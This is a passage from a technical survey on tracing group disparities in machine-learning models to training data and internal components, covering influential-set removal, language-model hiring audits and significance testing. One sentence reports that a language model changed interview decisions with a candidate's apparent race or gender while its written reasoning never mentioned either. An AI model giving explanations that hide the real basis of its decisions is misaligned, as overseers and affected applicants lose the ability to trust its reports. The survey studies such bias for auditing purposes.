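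Many of the removed examples were of similar types. The types with the lowest average scores included "young" people with gray hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Many of the photographs had wrong labels, for example because an annotator had apparently mistaken platinum blond hair for gray. Deleting the five lowest-scoring types raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. That gain is about three-fifths of the improvement from choosing examples one by one, so these easily described types account for much of the problem, but not all of it.

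AUTO-D3M also finds the groups. It assumes that a badly served group depends on different training examples from everyone else. Within each class, it collects the coefficient vectors of the validation examples, finds the direction in which they vary most, and splits the examples along it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this separated pictures of tench (a fish) that include people from those that don't. The method isn't always fully automatic. On MultiNLI, the researchers looked at several directions and picked the one that captured negation. No method can find every possible group without labels. Any imperfect model has an accuracy of zero on the "group" consisting of exactly the cases it gets wrong.

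### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how much of a dataset someone would have to drop to overturn a study's conclusion. They define the most influential set, for a given share of the data, as the one whose removal changes the result most. They also look for the smallest share whose removal would produce a chosen change, such as a reversed sign.

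Their approximation estimates every record's influence, then removes the records in order, starting with the most influential, until the predicted change is large enough. They then repeat the analysis without those records. In a study of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households, access to credit appeared to lower household profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, though the effect was not statistically significant. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.40, and removing 15 changed it to +7.03, which was significant. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, applied the idea to differences between healthy and diseased cells, and found thousands of genes whose results they could flip by dropping under 1% of the cells.

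A bank can use the same procedure to ask how few loan files determine which group is ahead:

1. Estimate each file's influence on a smooth version of the gap $F$, with the leading group first so that $F$ is positive.
2. Sort the files from the most negative influence upward, and add up the influences until the predicted reduction exceeds $F$.
3. Retrain without those files and count actual decisions in each group.
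4. Retrain with shorter lists too, to see whether fewer removals would do.

The last step matters because summed influences can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a group. In the credit history model, removing a long-history borrower who repaid has an estimated effect on the gap of −0.0012, and removing a short-history borrower who defaulted has an estimated effect of −0.00015. By these estimates, closing a gap of 0.09 would require removing all 40 of the first kind and 280 of the second, or 30% of the data. The estimates sorted the borrowers correctly, but the predicted number was about ten times too high, since removing the first 30 on the list closes the gap and removing the 31st reverses it.

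If retraining reverses the gap, the bank has proved that such a set exists. If it doesn't, another set of the same size might still do so. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve this problem for some regression coefficients. Removing a set $T$ changes the coefficient by a ratio,

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in T}w_i}{C-\sum_{i\in T}c_i},$$

where $w_i$ measures how hard record $i$ pulls on the coefficient, $c_i$ is the information it carries about it, and $C$ is the total information. Their algorithm guesses a value $\eta$ for the largest possible change, picks the $k$ records with the highest $w_i+\eta c_i$, replaces $\eta$ with the change that those records produce, and repeats until the set stays the same. It is exact and usually needs about three rounds. The results show that the best set of ten records need not contain the best set of nine, so a search that removes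 one record at a time can take a wrong turn and never recover. The method does not carry over directly to the approval gap of a classifier, which is not a ratio of this kind.

The closest published application to a group disparity also concerns regression coefficients. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) fitted a regression to the Adult dataset in which the coefficient for being male was 0.062. Dropping the most influential 1% of the data, 325 people, could lower it to 0.021 or raise it to 0.099 without changing its sign. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, dropping 77 people changed the coefficient for students of "other" race from −0.041 to +0.112. Only 378 people belonged to that category, so the coefficient is less fragile than the small number of dropped people suggests, and Konrad and Kuschnig judged the change to be within expected variation.

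### What a small set means

Broderick and colleagues show that fragility depends mainly on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data. Let $I_i$ be the influence of file $i$ on the gap, and let $\sigma=\sqrt{n\sum_i I_i^2}$. According to the linear estimate, dropping a share $\alpha$ of the files can reverse the gap only if

$$\frac{F}{\sigma}\le\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

and for most data the true limit is lower. If the influences follow a bell curve, the limit for 1% of the files is about 0.027. This doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, although the standard error, which is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt n$, does. With 10,000 files, dropping 1% could reverse a gap of up to 2.7 standard errors. With a million files, it could reverse a gap of up to 27. So a gap can be highly significant and still depend on 1% of the data, even if every record is correct.

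In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove that ordinary linear regression withstands the removal of any small set if the data are well behaved, where "small" means a share that goes to zero as the dataset grows. They acknowledge that someone who can remove a fixed share can always change the fit. They also reexamined two economic datasets whose results earlier researchers had reversed by removing few records. In one, many of those records had outcomes 5 to 20 standard deviations above the mean. In the other, the records came from a few countries and years. If removing five files reverses a bank's result, the bank therefore has good reason to read those files, but a reversal after removing 10% of its files is unremarkable.

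*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) points out that if removing a small set of data points can never reverse a finding, the finding would also hold in any population that differs from this one only by lacking a small part of it.

### Objections to calling the removed data responsible

All three methods rely on removal, which can close a gap by making the model worse for everybody. In the credit history model, the mean scores are 0.74 in A and 0.65 in B. Removing the 30 borrowers who repaid lowers both to 0.50. Removing the 375 who defaulted raises both to 0.80, which would lead the bank to lend to many people who won't repay. Both sets have a responsibility of 1, but neither removal corrects an error, because the original scores matched the true repayment rates.

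Experiments with machine unlearning show the same problem. These methods try to erase the effect of chosen training data without full retraining. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), the most aggressive methods nearly eliminated the gaps between groups in image classification, but performance fell steeply. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines how making a classifier forget one group can shift its predictions toward similar remaining groups.

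Pradhan and colleagues anticipate an extreme version of this objection. They agree that deleting all the data would leave a perfectly unbiased model that guesses at random, and that this would explain nothing. They therefore penalize large subsets, which rules out deleting everything but can favor the wrong set among smaller ones. The 30 borrowers who repaid make up 3% of the data and the 375 who defaulted make up 36%, so a ranking by responsibility per file puts the first set far ahead, even though removing it lowers everyone's score.

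D3M handles this problem better because it doesn't target the gap. An example that helps every group has a positive alignment score and stays in the data, even if it helps the best-served group most. The method can still reduce accuracy in a well-served group, so users still need to check each group's results after retraining. Gopher's users should do the same, because its main results report how much of the gap each removal eliminated but not how the removal affected accuracy.

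A second objection is that many different subsets may account for the disparity equally well. Any 31 of the 40 long-history borrowers who repaid would reverse the gap, so there are more than 270 million possible sets and no particular borrower is necessary. Small technical differences can also change the explanation. When Pradhan and colleagues tried a simpler search based on individual influences, they got entirely different explanations depending on which of two software libraries they used to fit the model.

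One response is to report the type of record instead of the individuals. "Long-history borrowers who repaid" describes all 270 million sets, and Gopher's conditions provide this kind of description. Another is to report how many removals it takes. In their work on exact search, Konrad and Kuschnig show that when two sets have nearly equal effects, small errors can change which one ranks first while barely changing the size of the largest effect. The bank could then say that removing 3% of its files changes which group is ahead, without blaming particular files.

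Defenders can also point out that removal is a real experiment on the training process, and that its effect depends on which data is removed. In *AIM* (2024), removing random examples did not make models fairer. Pradhan and colleagues planted misleading records, none of which a standard outlier detector caught. When they clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records.

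But the experiment only shows what the model would have learned from different data. It doesn't show whether the records are wrong, and the developers of these methods mostly don't claim it does. Konrad and Kuschnig call their sets "diagnostic rather than prescriptive", since a set may reflect contamination, a real difference between subgroups or a flaw in the model. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep a fragile result but be more cautious about applying it to other populations. A bank that finds an influential subset should compare it with the original paperwork. If the entries are wrong, the bank can correct them and retrain the model. If they are right, deleting them would remove accurate records of the bank's experience from the training data.

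## Group disparities in language models

The methods described so far suit tabular data with one column per feature and a training set small enough to make retraining practical. A language model takes text as input, and its features are words or internal components. It usually gets information about a person's group from a name, a pronoun or a phrase. Retraining it from scratch costs too much for an ordinary audit.

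Suppose the bank also uses a language model to screen job applicants. To measure a disparity, it can take $N$ résumés and write two versions of each, $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$, identical except for a name typical of group A or group B. With $\hat Y=1$ if the model recommends an interview, the disparity is an average over matched prompts:

$$D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\hat Y(x_i^A)-\hat Y(x_i^B)\bigr].$$

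With 1,000 résumés, the results might look like this:

| | Interview with B's name | No interview with B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with A's name | 300 | 40 |
| No interview with A's name | 100 | 560 |

The model recommends 34% of the A versions and 40% of the B versions, so the gap is −0.06. The name changes the decision on 140 résumés, 100 times in B's favor and 40 times in A's.

Like the discriminative risk in FairSHAP, this gap measures only the effect of changing the group signal, here a name. It can be zero even if the model selects real applicants from the two groups for interviews at different rates.

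Besides suggesting different groups, names differ in how a language model splits them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined almost half a million first names and found that how likely a name is to have its own token varies between race and gender groups, even after accounting for the name's frequency and length. Part of a matched gap could therefore reflect how familiar the names are to the model.

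### Attribution to words and internal components

If two versions of a résumé differ only in the name, using one as the baseline for the other attributes the whole score gap to the name, which reveals little. The bank could instead attribute each version's score against a neutral baseline and subtract one set of attributions from the other, as Lundberg did for tabular data. That might show that a career break lowers the score more with one name than with the other. Since each résumé has different words, the bank would have to add up the attributions by category, such as education or work history, before averaging over pairs.

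Internal components are easier to compare across prompts. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. A component can be one of these numbers or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of them. Let $m(x)$ be the log-odds of "yes" over "no", a smooth surrogate for the decision. A method called attribution patching estimates the contribution of component $c$ to the difference within pair $i$ as

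$$a_{c,i}=\bigl[c(x_i^A)-c(x_i^B)\bigr]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial c}(x_i^B),$$

the change in the component times the output's sensitivity to it. The average of $a_{c,i}$ over all pairs is the component's estimated contribution to the gap in mean log-odds.

This average can hide a component that matters in every pair. Suppose a component is always 1 higher for A's name, and its sensitivity is +0.4 for engineering jobs and −0.4 for nursing jobs. If the résumés are split evenly between the two kinds of job, its average contribution is zero, even though it shifts the log-odds by 0.4 in every pair. Reporting a separate average for each kind of job would reveal these shifts.

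Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measure contributions by intervening on the model. Their prompts keep the group fixed and vary the stereotype, for instance by calling Italians "lazy" in one sentence and "diligent" in the other. The bias $B$ is the model's average preference, in log probability, for the stereotyped sentence. They add noise to the word that names the group, restore one activation to its original value, and calculate

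$$\frac{B_{\text{restored}}-B_{\text{noisy}}}{B_{\text{original}}-B_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the activation restores the whole preference, and a negative value means it shifts the preference in the opposite direction. The formula divides one average by another, so effects of opposite sign can cancel in the denominator and make the result meaningless. If the noise lowers the preference by 0.50 for one prompt and raises it by 0.48 for another, the denominator is only 0.01. An activation that restores 0.02 on average then appears to account for 200% of the bias.

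Another method, integrated gap gradients, attributes the difference in a model's predictions for two demographic terms to individual neurons. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) argues that this captures bias only within the pairs of terms an analyst has specified, not between terms from different pairs.

### Editing race and gender directions in hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the most direct evidence linking a hiring gap to internal representations. Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from information technology workers and asked commercial and open-weight models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results average over the four.

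With simple prompts, the gaps were small. Adding a description of the company from Meta's careers page produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in three commercial models, and raised the gap in the open-weight model Mistral Small from 2 to 11 points. Whenever such racial or gender gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

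The models' own explanations did not reveal the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the models on a separate set of synthetic prompts and subtracted the mean activations for one racial group from those for the other. They divided each number in the result by its standard deviation and scaled the whole to length 1, giving a direction $u$. They then edited each activation vector $v$ while the model ran:

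$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 3 and 1, for instance, the edit moves every activation to 2. They did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer and token.

After the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. That suggests the direction represents something broader than particular names.

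The edit had other effects too. This table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its average interview rate with realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
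| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B. Raising one group's rate to match the other's increases the average by at most half the gap. The largest gap they report for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, so correcting bias could explain a rise of at most 7.5 points, but the rate rose by 13.5.

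The experiment is good evidence that the gap depends on information along these directions. It does not show why the models favored one group, or where in the model the gap arises, because the researchers edited every layer at once. In an exploratory analysis, they used attribution patching to look for race and gender features in models that seemed unbiased on simple prompts. Models with more such features tended to have larger gaps on realistic prompts, but the researchers tested too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

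Race and gender may affect decisions partly through the model's estimate of competence. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction that represents a person's expertise, and moving activations along it changed hiring rates in every model tested. It also reports that models' representations often distinguish between groups more than their behavior does, so a difference in representation is not enough to show a difference in decisions.

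An explanation of one model's gap may not apply to the next model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with more than 24,000 matched pairs each. OpenAI's 2023 model favored white candidates by 2.12 points, its 2024 model favored Black candidates by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model had no significant gap.

### Tracing bias to pretraining data

No published study appears to have used influence estimates to trace a measured group disparity in a large language model to its training examples and then retrained the model to check the result. Sattigeri and colleagues' work on toxicity classifiers comes close but did not involve retraining.

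In *Rewriting History*, the closest work on pretraining data, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoid full retraining by returning to a saved checkpoint and repeating a short stretch of training with altered documents. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data and checkpoints are public. They tested the models on WinoBias, where a model must decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to. They measured disparity as accuracy when the pronoun fits the profession's stereotype minus accuracy when it doesn't.

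The researchers chose sentence pairs that the model got right only with the stereotyped pronoun. They found training documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs, swapped the gender of the pronouns, and repeated 150 or 500 training steps on the edited documents. This narrowed the gap in both models compared with repeating the same steps on the original documents, both for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

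Retraining did change the measured disparity, though only for a short stretch early in training. The researchers selected documents by matching words, so some of the pronouns they swapped may have referred to someone other than the person with the profession. They did not test whether selecting documents by influence estimates would have worked better.

Yahia and colleagues compared whole data sources, using 25 models with a billion parameters each that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions on them. Whether Reddit "causes" racial bias thus depends on the benchmark. The effects of mixing two datasets did not follow a straight line either:

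| Share of the DCLM dataset (the rest is Dolma) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped choices on StereoSet | 61.0% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 61.9% |

Some of this variation may be noise. If it isn't, adding up a separate effect for each dataset could not reproduce the peak at 75%.

The training stage responsible for a disparity also depends on how the disparity is measured. In Yahia and colleagues' experiments, most bias appeared early in pretraining, and later training changed it little. But for *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write stories about people with given occupations. Each stage after pretraining increased the odds that the model would make the person female.

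### Estimating the influence of a set with AirRep

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, takes little enough computation that researchers can repeat it thousands of times. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and recorded its loss on held-out text. They used these losses to train AirRep, their method for measuring the influence of training data, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss.

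AirRep converts each text into a vector $e$ of 384 numbers. The score of a set $S$ for a test example $x$ is

$$f(x,S)=e(x)^\top\sum_{z\in S}\alpha_z\,e(z),\qquad \alpha_z=\frac{\exp|e(x)^\top e(z)|}{\sum_{z'\in S}\exp|e(x)^\top e(z')|}.$$

The weights $\alpha_z$ are largest for the examples most relevant to $x$. For a set of two examples whose products with $e(x)$ are 3 and 0, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 2.86, whereas a plain average would give 1.5. As with Heo and colleagues' interaction term, an example's contribution depends on the other examples in the set. But the weights add up to 1, so ten copies of an example get the same score as one. AirRep therefore suits comparisons between sets of similar size and does not estimate how much a disparity would change if the bank removed a set.

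Sun and colleagues tested the scores by fine-tuning models on 100 new random subsets from each of four datasets. AirRep's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the actual results, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method, which needed about 80 times as much computation. Without the weights, AirRep's correlation was 0.20. All three correlations are low, partly because random subsets of the same data tend to produce similar models.

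For each of 66 language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples that AirRep scored highest. These models did better than models trained on randomly selected examples and about as well as models trained on all the data. The experiment tested adding useful examples, but it did not test removing harmful ones or measure bias.

To apply AirRep to the hiring gap, the bank could score a set of training examples for the answer "yes" to each version of a résumé, then subtract one score from the other. But the two versions are nearly identical, so their vectors would probably be very similar too, and the small difference between the scores could easily be mostly error.

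### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

Even if influence estimates find relevant examples, removing those examples may do little. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They estimated each fine-tuning example's influence on this behavior, approximating the Hessian separately for each layer. They then selected the 2.5% of examples estimated to encourage abstention most ("helpful") and the 2.5% estimated to discourage it most ("harmful").

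Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and was no more reliable than doing the same to random examples. Trying other weights did not help. Keeping the questions but replacing the answers with refusals to answer worked much better. This table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
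|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

There was some cost, since the models also declined to answer more questions that did have answers.

This resembles the earlier result for logistic regression, in which flipping a label could have a much larger effect than deleting the example. The influence estimates were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but much less reliable for predicting the effect of removing them, which is the prediction needed to explain a disparity.

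A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. On one benchmark, rewriting "helpful" examples as refusals raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880, while deleting either the "helpful" or the "harmful" examples lowered it to 0.784. On BBQ, a set of questions that measures social bias, these models scored between 0.328 and 0.371, compared with 0.368 originally. The largest change came from rewriting random examples. The researchers had selected examples for their influence on refusal, so these scores do not show what selecting for influence on bias would achieve.

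A high influence score also doesn't show that an example has the property an analyst cares about. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring examples had that property. A document could score highly for a biased answer about a nurse because it is about hospitals, regardless of what it implies about gender.

Rewriting is harder to apply to a group disparity than to abstention. Luo and colleagues say their method works best for behaviors where it is clear what a better or worse response would be. A recommendation to interview someone is biased only relative to the decision on a matched candidate. A developer could rewrite fine-tuning examples so that matched résumés always get the same answer. If this closed the gap, it would show that the new answers can correct the disparity, but not that the original answers caused it.

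## Sampling error, training randomness and statistical tests

Gaps and attributions are estimates that would change with different applicants, reference data or training runs. A statistical test assesses whether an estimate is larger than this variation would produce if a particular null hypothesis were true, and different claims require different null hypotheses.

| Null hypothesis | Claim that rejecting it supports |
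|---|---|
| The groups have equal approval rates. | The gap also exists among applicants outside the sample. |
| A feature contributes nothing to a group's approval rate. | The feature matters for that group's rate. |
| A feature contributes equally to both groups' rates. | The feature widens or narrows the gap. |
| Removing a training subset changes the gap no more than removing a random subset of the same size. | The subset has an unusual effect on the gap. |

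If education raises approvals by 0.10 in both groups, the bank can show that education matters in each group, but that is not evidence that education explains the gap between them. Failing to reject a hypothesis also does not establish it, because there may be too little data.

### Few people evaluated

Suppose the bank approves 30% of 500 applicants in group A and 25% of 500 in group B. The standard error of the 0.05 gap is

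$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{500}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{500}}\approx0.028,$$

and the 95% interval is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or −0.005 to 0.105. The data are compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05, the bank would need about 1,250 people per group. It would need still more for the equal opportunity difference, which counts only those who would repay.

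Percentage shares of such a gap are very unstable. Suppose income contributes 0.04 and repayment history 0.01, or 80% and 20% of the gap. In another sample, history might contribute −0.03 instead. The gap is then 0.01, and the shares are 400% and −300%, although income's contribution has not changed. If the interval for the gap includes zero, the divisor could be arbitrarily close to zero, so the data may not put any limit on the size of a share.

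### Coalitions, baselines and training runs

Software that samples feature coalitions adds its own error. If a feature's marginal contribution to the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 across feature orders, averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.01, and averaging over 10,000 gives 0.001. More computation can make this error negligible, but it doesn't reduce the error of 0.028 that comes from having few applicants.

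The baseline is partly a random sample and partly a choice. If the bank compares applicants with 100 reference people, it can draw another 100 and see how much the attributions change. But a confidence interval doesn't account for the choice to compare applicants with the whole population instead of, say, one ideal borrower. The bank has to justify that choice or report results for several baselines.

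Training is also random, because neural networks start from random weights and are trained on the data in a random order. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times on census data. Gaps in error rates between the sexes varied widely across runs, much more than overall performance did. Most of the variation came from the order of the training examples, and the model's predictions were most volatile for underrepresented groups. Instead of training many models, they suggest measuring how the gap changes between passes through the data in one training run, which takes less compute.

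A confidence interval computed from a single training run can miss the variation between runs entirely. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six random seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate differed by up to 4.68 points between runs, but a bootstrap interval from resampling one run's test recordings was only 1.76 points wide. Standard validation would not have revealed the problem, because error rates on ordinary held-out recordings differed by just 0.04 points between runs. The effect was smaller but still present when they used about twice as much training data with more variety.

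The bank needs to count this variation if it claims that its data or training method produces a gap, but not if it is only describing the deployed model.

Even a fixed model can give different results on different hardware or software. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a language model with 24 billion parameters in a lower-precision format. The gap between men and women in predicted employment fell from 0.057 to 0.042, which turned a fail into a pass under a limit of 0.05. When they made both versions select the same number of people, the lower-precision version no longer passed. When they changed only the arithmetic and kept the stored weights the same, some individual decisions changed, but no verdict changed in their main tests. At the original thresholds, every verdict that changed had a sampling interval that included the limit, so it was already uncertain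 because of sampling error.

### A test of equal contributions

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues test whether a feature contributes equally to two groups' results. They use Shapley's formula twice. In the first stage, the players are the groups. Let $v(S)$ be the true positive rate among the people in $S$, divided by the rate that a random classifier would achieve, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. For men $M$ and women $W$,

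$$\varphi_M=\tfrac12\bigl[v(M\cup W)+v(M)-v(W)\bigr],\qquad \varphi_W=\tfrac12\bigl[v(M\cup W)+v(W)-v(M)\bigr].$$

Subtracting gives $\varphi_M-\varphi_W=v(M)-v(W)$, which is the equal opportunity difference divided by the random classifier's rate. The first stage therefore restates the gap without explaining it. The same construction works for approval rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values.

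On Adult, using only age, education, working hours and marital status, the values were 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women, a difference of 0.482 (95% interval 0.407 to 0.557). The random classifier's rate was 0.5, so this difference means the model found high earners about 24 percentage points more often among men than among women. The researchers say that men account for 65% of the model's improvement over the random classifier. But 65% is men's share of the two values' sum, 1.61, which is the full ratio of the model's rate to the random one. The improvement is only 0.61.

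The second stage repeats this calculation with different subsets of features and uses the results as payoffs in a game among the features. It gives feature $i$ a contribution $C_{M,i}$ to the men's value and $C_{W,i}$ to the women's. If the two are equal in the population, the statistic

$$Z_i=\frac{\hat C_{M,i}-\hat C_{W,i}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat C_{M,i})+\operatorname{Var}(\hat C_{W,i})-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat C_{M,i},\hat C_{W,i})}}$$

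approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The covariance is needed because each group's value depends on both groups' data.

| Feature | Men | Women | Difference | 95% interval from the formula | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 | 0.399 to 0.459 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 | 0.251 to 0.312 |
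| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 | 0.012 to 0.125 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 | −0.377 to −0.210 |

Age and hours widen the gap. Education contributes significantly in each group, but its two contributions do not differ significantly by the formula. Marital status helps the model find high-earning women more than high-earning men, so it narrows the gap. The researchers nonetheless list it among the features that generate unfairness. A significant difference in contributions shows that a feature affects the gap, but only the sign of the difference shows whether the feature widens or narrows it.

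For the bootstrap, they resampled the test data 1,000 times, separately for each combination of sex and income label. This took between 78 and 99 minutes for each way of dividing the credit, while the formula took about 8 minutes for all five. They report that the two methods led to the same conclusions, but for education the bootstrap interval excludes zero and the formula's interval includes it. The formula's intervals are also roughly twice as wide, so at least one method misestimates the uncertainty. Both methods treat the trained models as fixed, so neither accounts for variation from training.

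The researchers then adjusted the model's decisions to equalize error rates. The difference fell from 0.482 to 0.047, with an interval of −0.028 to 0.122, and no feature's contributions differed significantly. The upper end of the interval still allows a gap of 6 percentage points in true positive rates. The adjustment also lowered the overall true positive rate from about 81% to 68%.

### A vote among five allocation rules

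The Shapley value belongs to a family of rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The others give up the null player property. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use five of them:

- the Shapley value
- the Equal Surplus value, which gives each feature its worth alone plus an equal share of whatever remains
- the Consensus value, which is the average of the Shapley and Equal Surplus values
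- the Solidarity value, which shares marginal contributions among the members of each subset
- the Least Squares Prenucleolus, which keeps the difference between a subset's worth and its members' total credit as even as possible across subsets

A feature counts as a source of unfairness if at least three of the five tests reject equal contributions. All five tests rejected them for age and hours, four for marital status and one for education.

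The votes are far from independent, because all five rules use the same data and one is an average of two others. The 5% error rate applies to each test, not to the vote. If all five null hypotheses are true, the expected number of false rejections is 0.25, so the probability of three or more is at most 0.25/3, or about 8.3%.

More seriously, the rules measure different things. Education's contribution to the gap is +0.067 by the Shapley value and −0.152 by the Equal Surplus value. A majority could reject equal contributions even if the Shapley contributions were exactly equal. The bank would do better to choose one rule in advance and report the others to show how much the choice matters.

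### Intervals for explained variance

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) derived such intervals earlier for linear regression, in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*. Their payoff is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a set of features explains. They prove that the resulting Shapley values are jointly normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals without a bootstrap.

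The proof assumes that the data follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, or one from a somewhat wider class. Binary features may not satisfy this assumption. A version with weaker assumptions requires estimating many more quantities, 330 for ten features.

They compared models of Australian house prices from 2019 and from early in the pandemic in 2020. The models had nearly the same $R^2$, but some features' contributions differed significantly. A bank could compare separate regressions for two groups, A and B, in the same way. With independent samples, the covariance between the groups' estimates is zero. The results would show whether income explains more of the variation within A than within B, but not how much of the gap between A and B it explains.

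### Selection after a search

These tests assume that the bank chose what to test before looking at the results. Suppose it compares approval rates in 100 separate subgroups that have no real gaps, each with a standard error of 0.028. The largest apparent gap in one direction will typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.07. If the bank tests each gap at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. When the bank picks a subgroup or training subset because its score is extreme, that score alone doesn't show that something is wrong.

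Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The bank searches for a subgroup in one half of the applicants and tests only that subgroup on the other half. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. With 250 people per group instead of 500, the standard error in the earlier example rises from 0.028 to 0.040.

Splitting is harder for training subsets. The bank can select a subset by its effect on one set of applicants and measure its effect on another, but both measurements use the same training files. To rule out a chance pattern in those files, the bank needs new files. It can look in next year's files for a subset defined by a description, such as "loans from one branch to people under 30", but not for one defined only by a list of file numbers.

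A permutation test uses all the data. The bank shuffles the group labels, repeats the whole search and records the largest gap. If 12 of 999 shuffled searches find a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Shuffling only the labels of the subgroup the search selected would make the p-value too small, because the test would not account for the search.

Ginjala and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed by shuffling seed labels across a balanced grid of runs with three seeds and three levels of audio compression. They did not test the difference between the two most dissimilar seeds because they had chosen that pair after seeing the results. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8%. The shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.009.

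If the bank tests several hypotheses, it can correct the p-values instead. The Bonferroni method divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten features and a significance level of 0.05, it rejects only hypotheses with p-values up to 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015 and so on, and rejects every hypothesis up to the last one that falls within its limit. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012 and the rest are above 0.10, Bonferroni rejects one hypothesis and Benjamini–Hochberg rejects three. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections, which may be enough for a list of leads to investigate.

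### When an influential set is unusual

The most influential set has more influence than random sets of the same size by definition, so comparing it with them is uninformative. Konrad and Kuschnig instead compare its influence with the largest influence that sets of that size would have under ordinary sampling variation. Their test, which applies to linear regression, excludes the suspect records and divides the rest into blocks. It searches for the most influential set in each block and fits a distribution to the influence of these sets, correcting for the smaller size of the blocks.

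If the data have no heavy tails, or if the set grows with the dataset while remaining a vanishing share of it, the maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. With location $a$ and scale $b$, the p-value for an influence of $\delta$ is

$$1-\exp\bigl(-e^{-(\delta-a)/b}\bigr).$$

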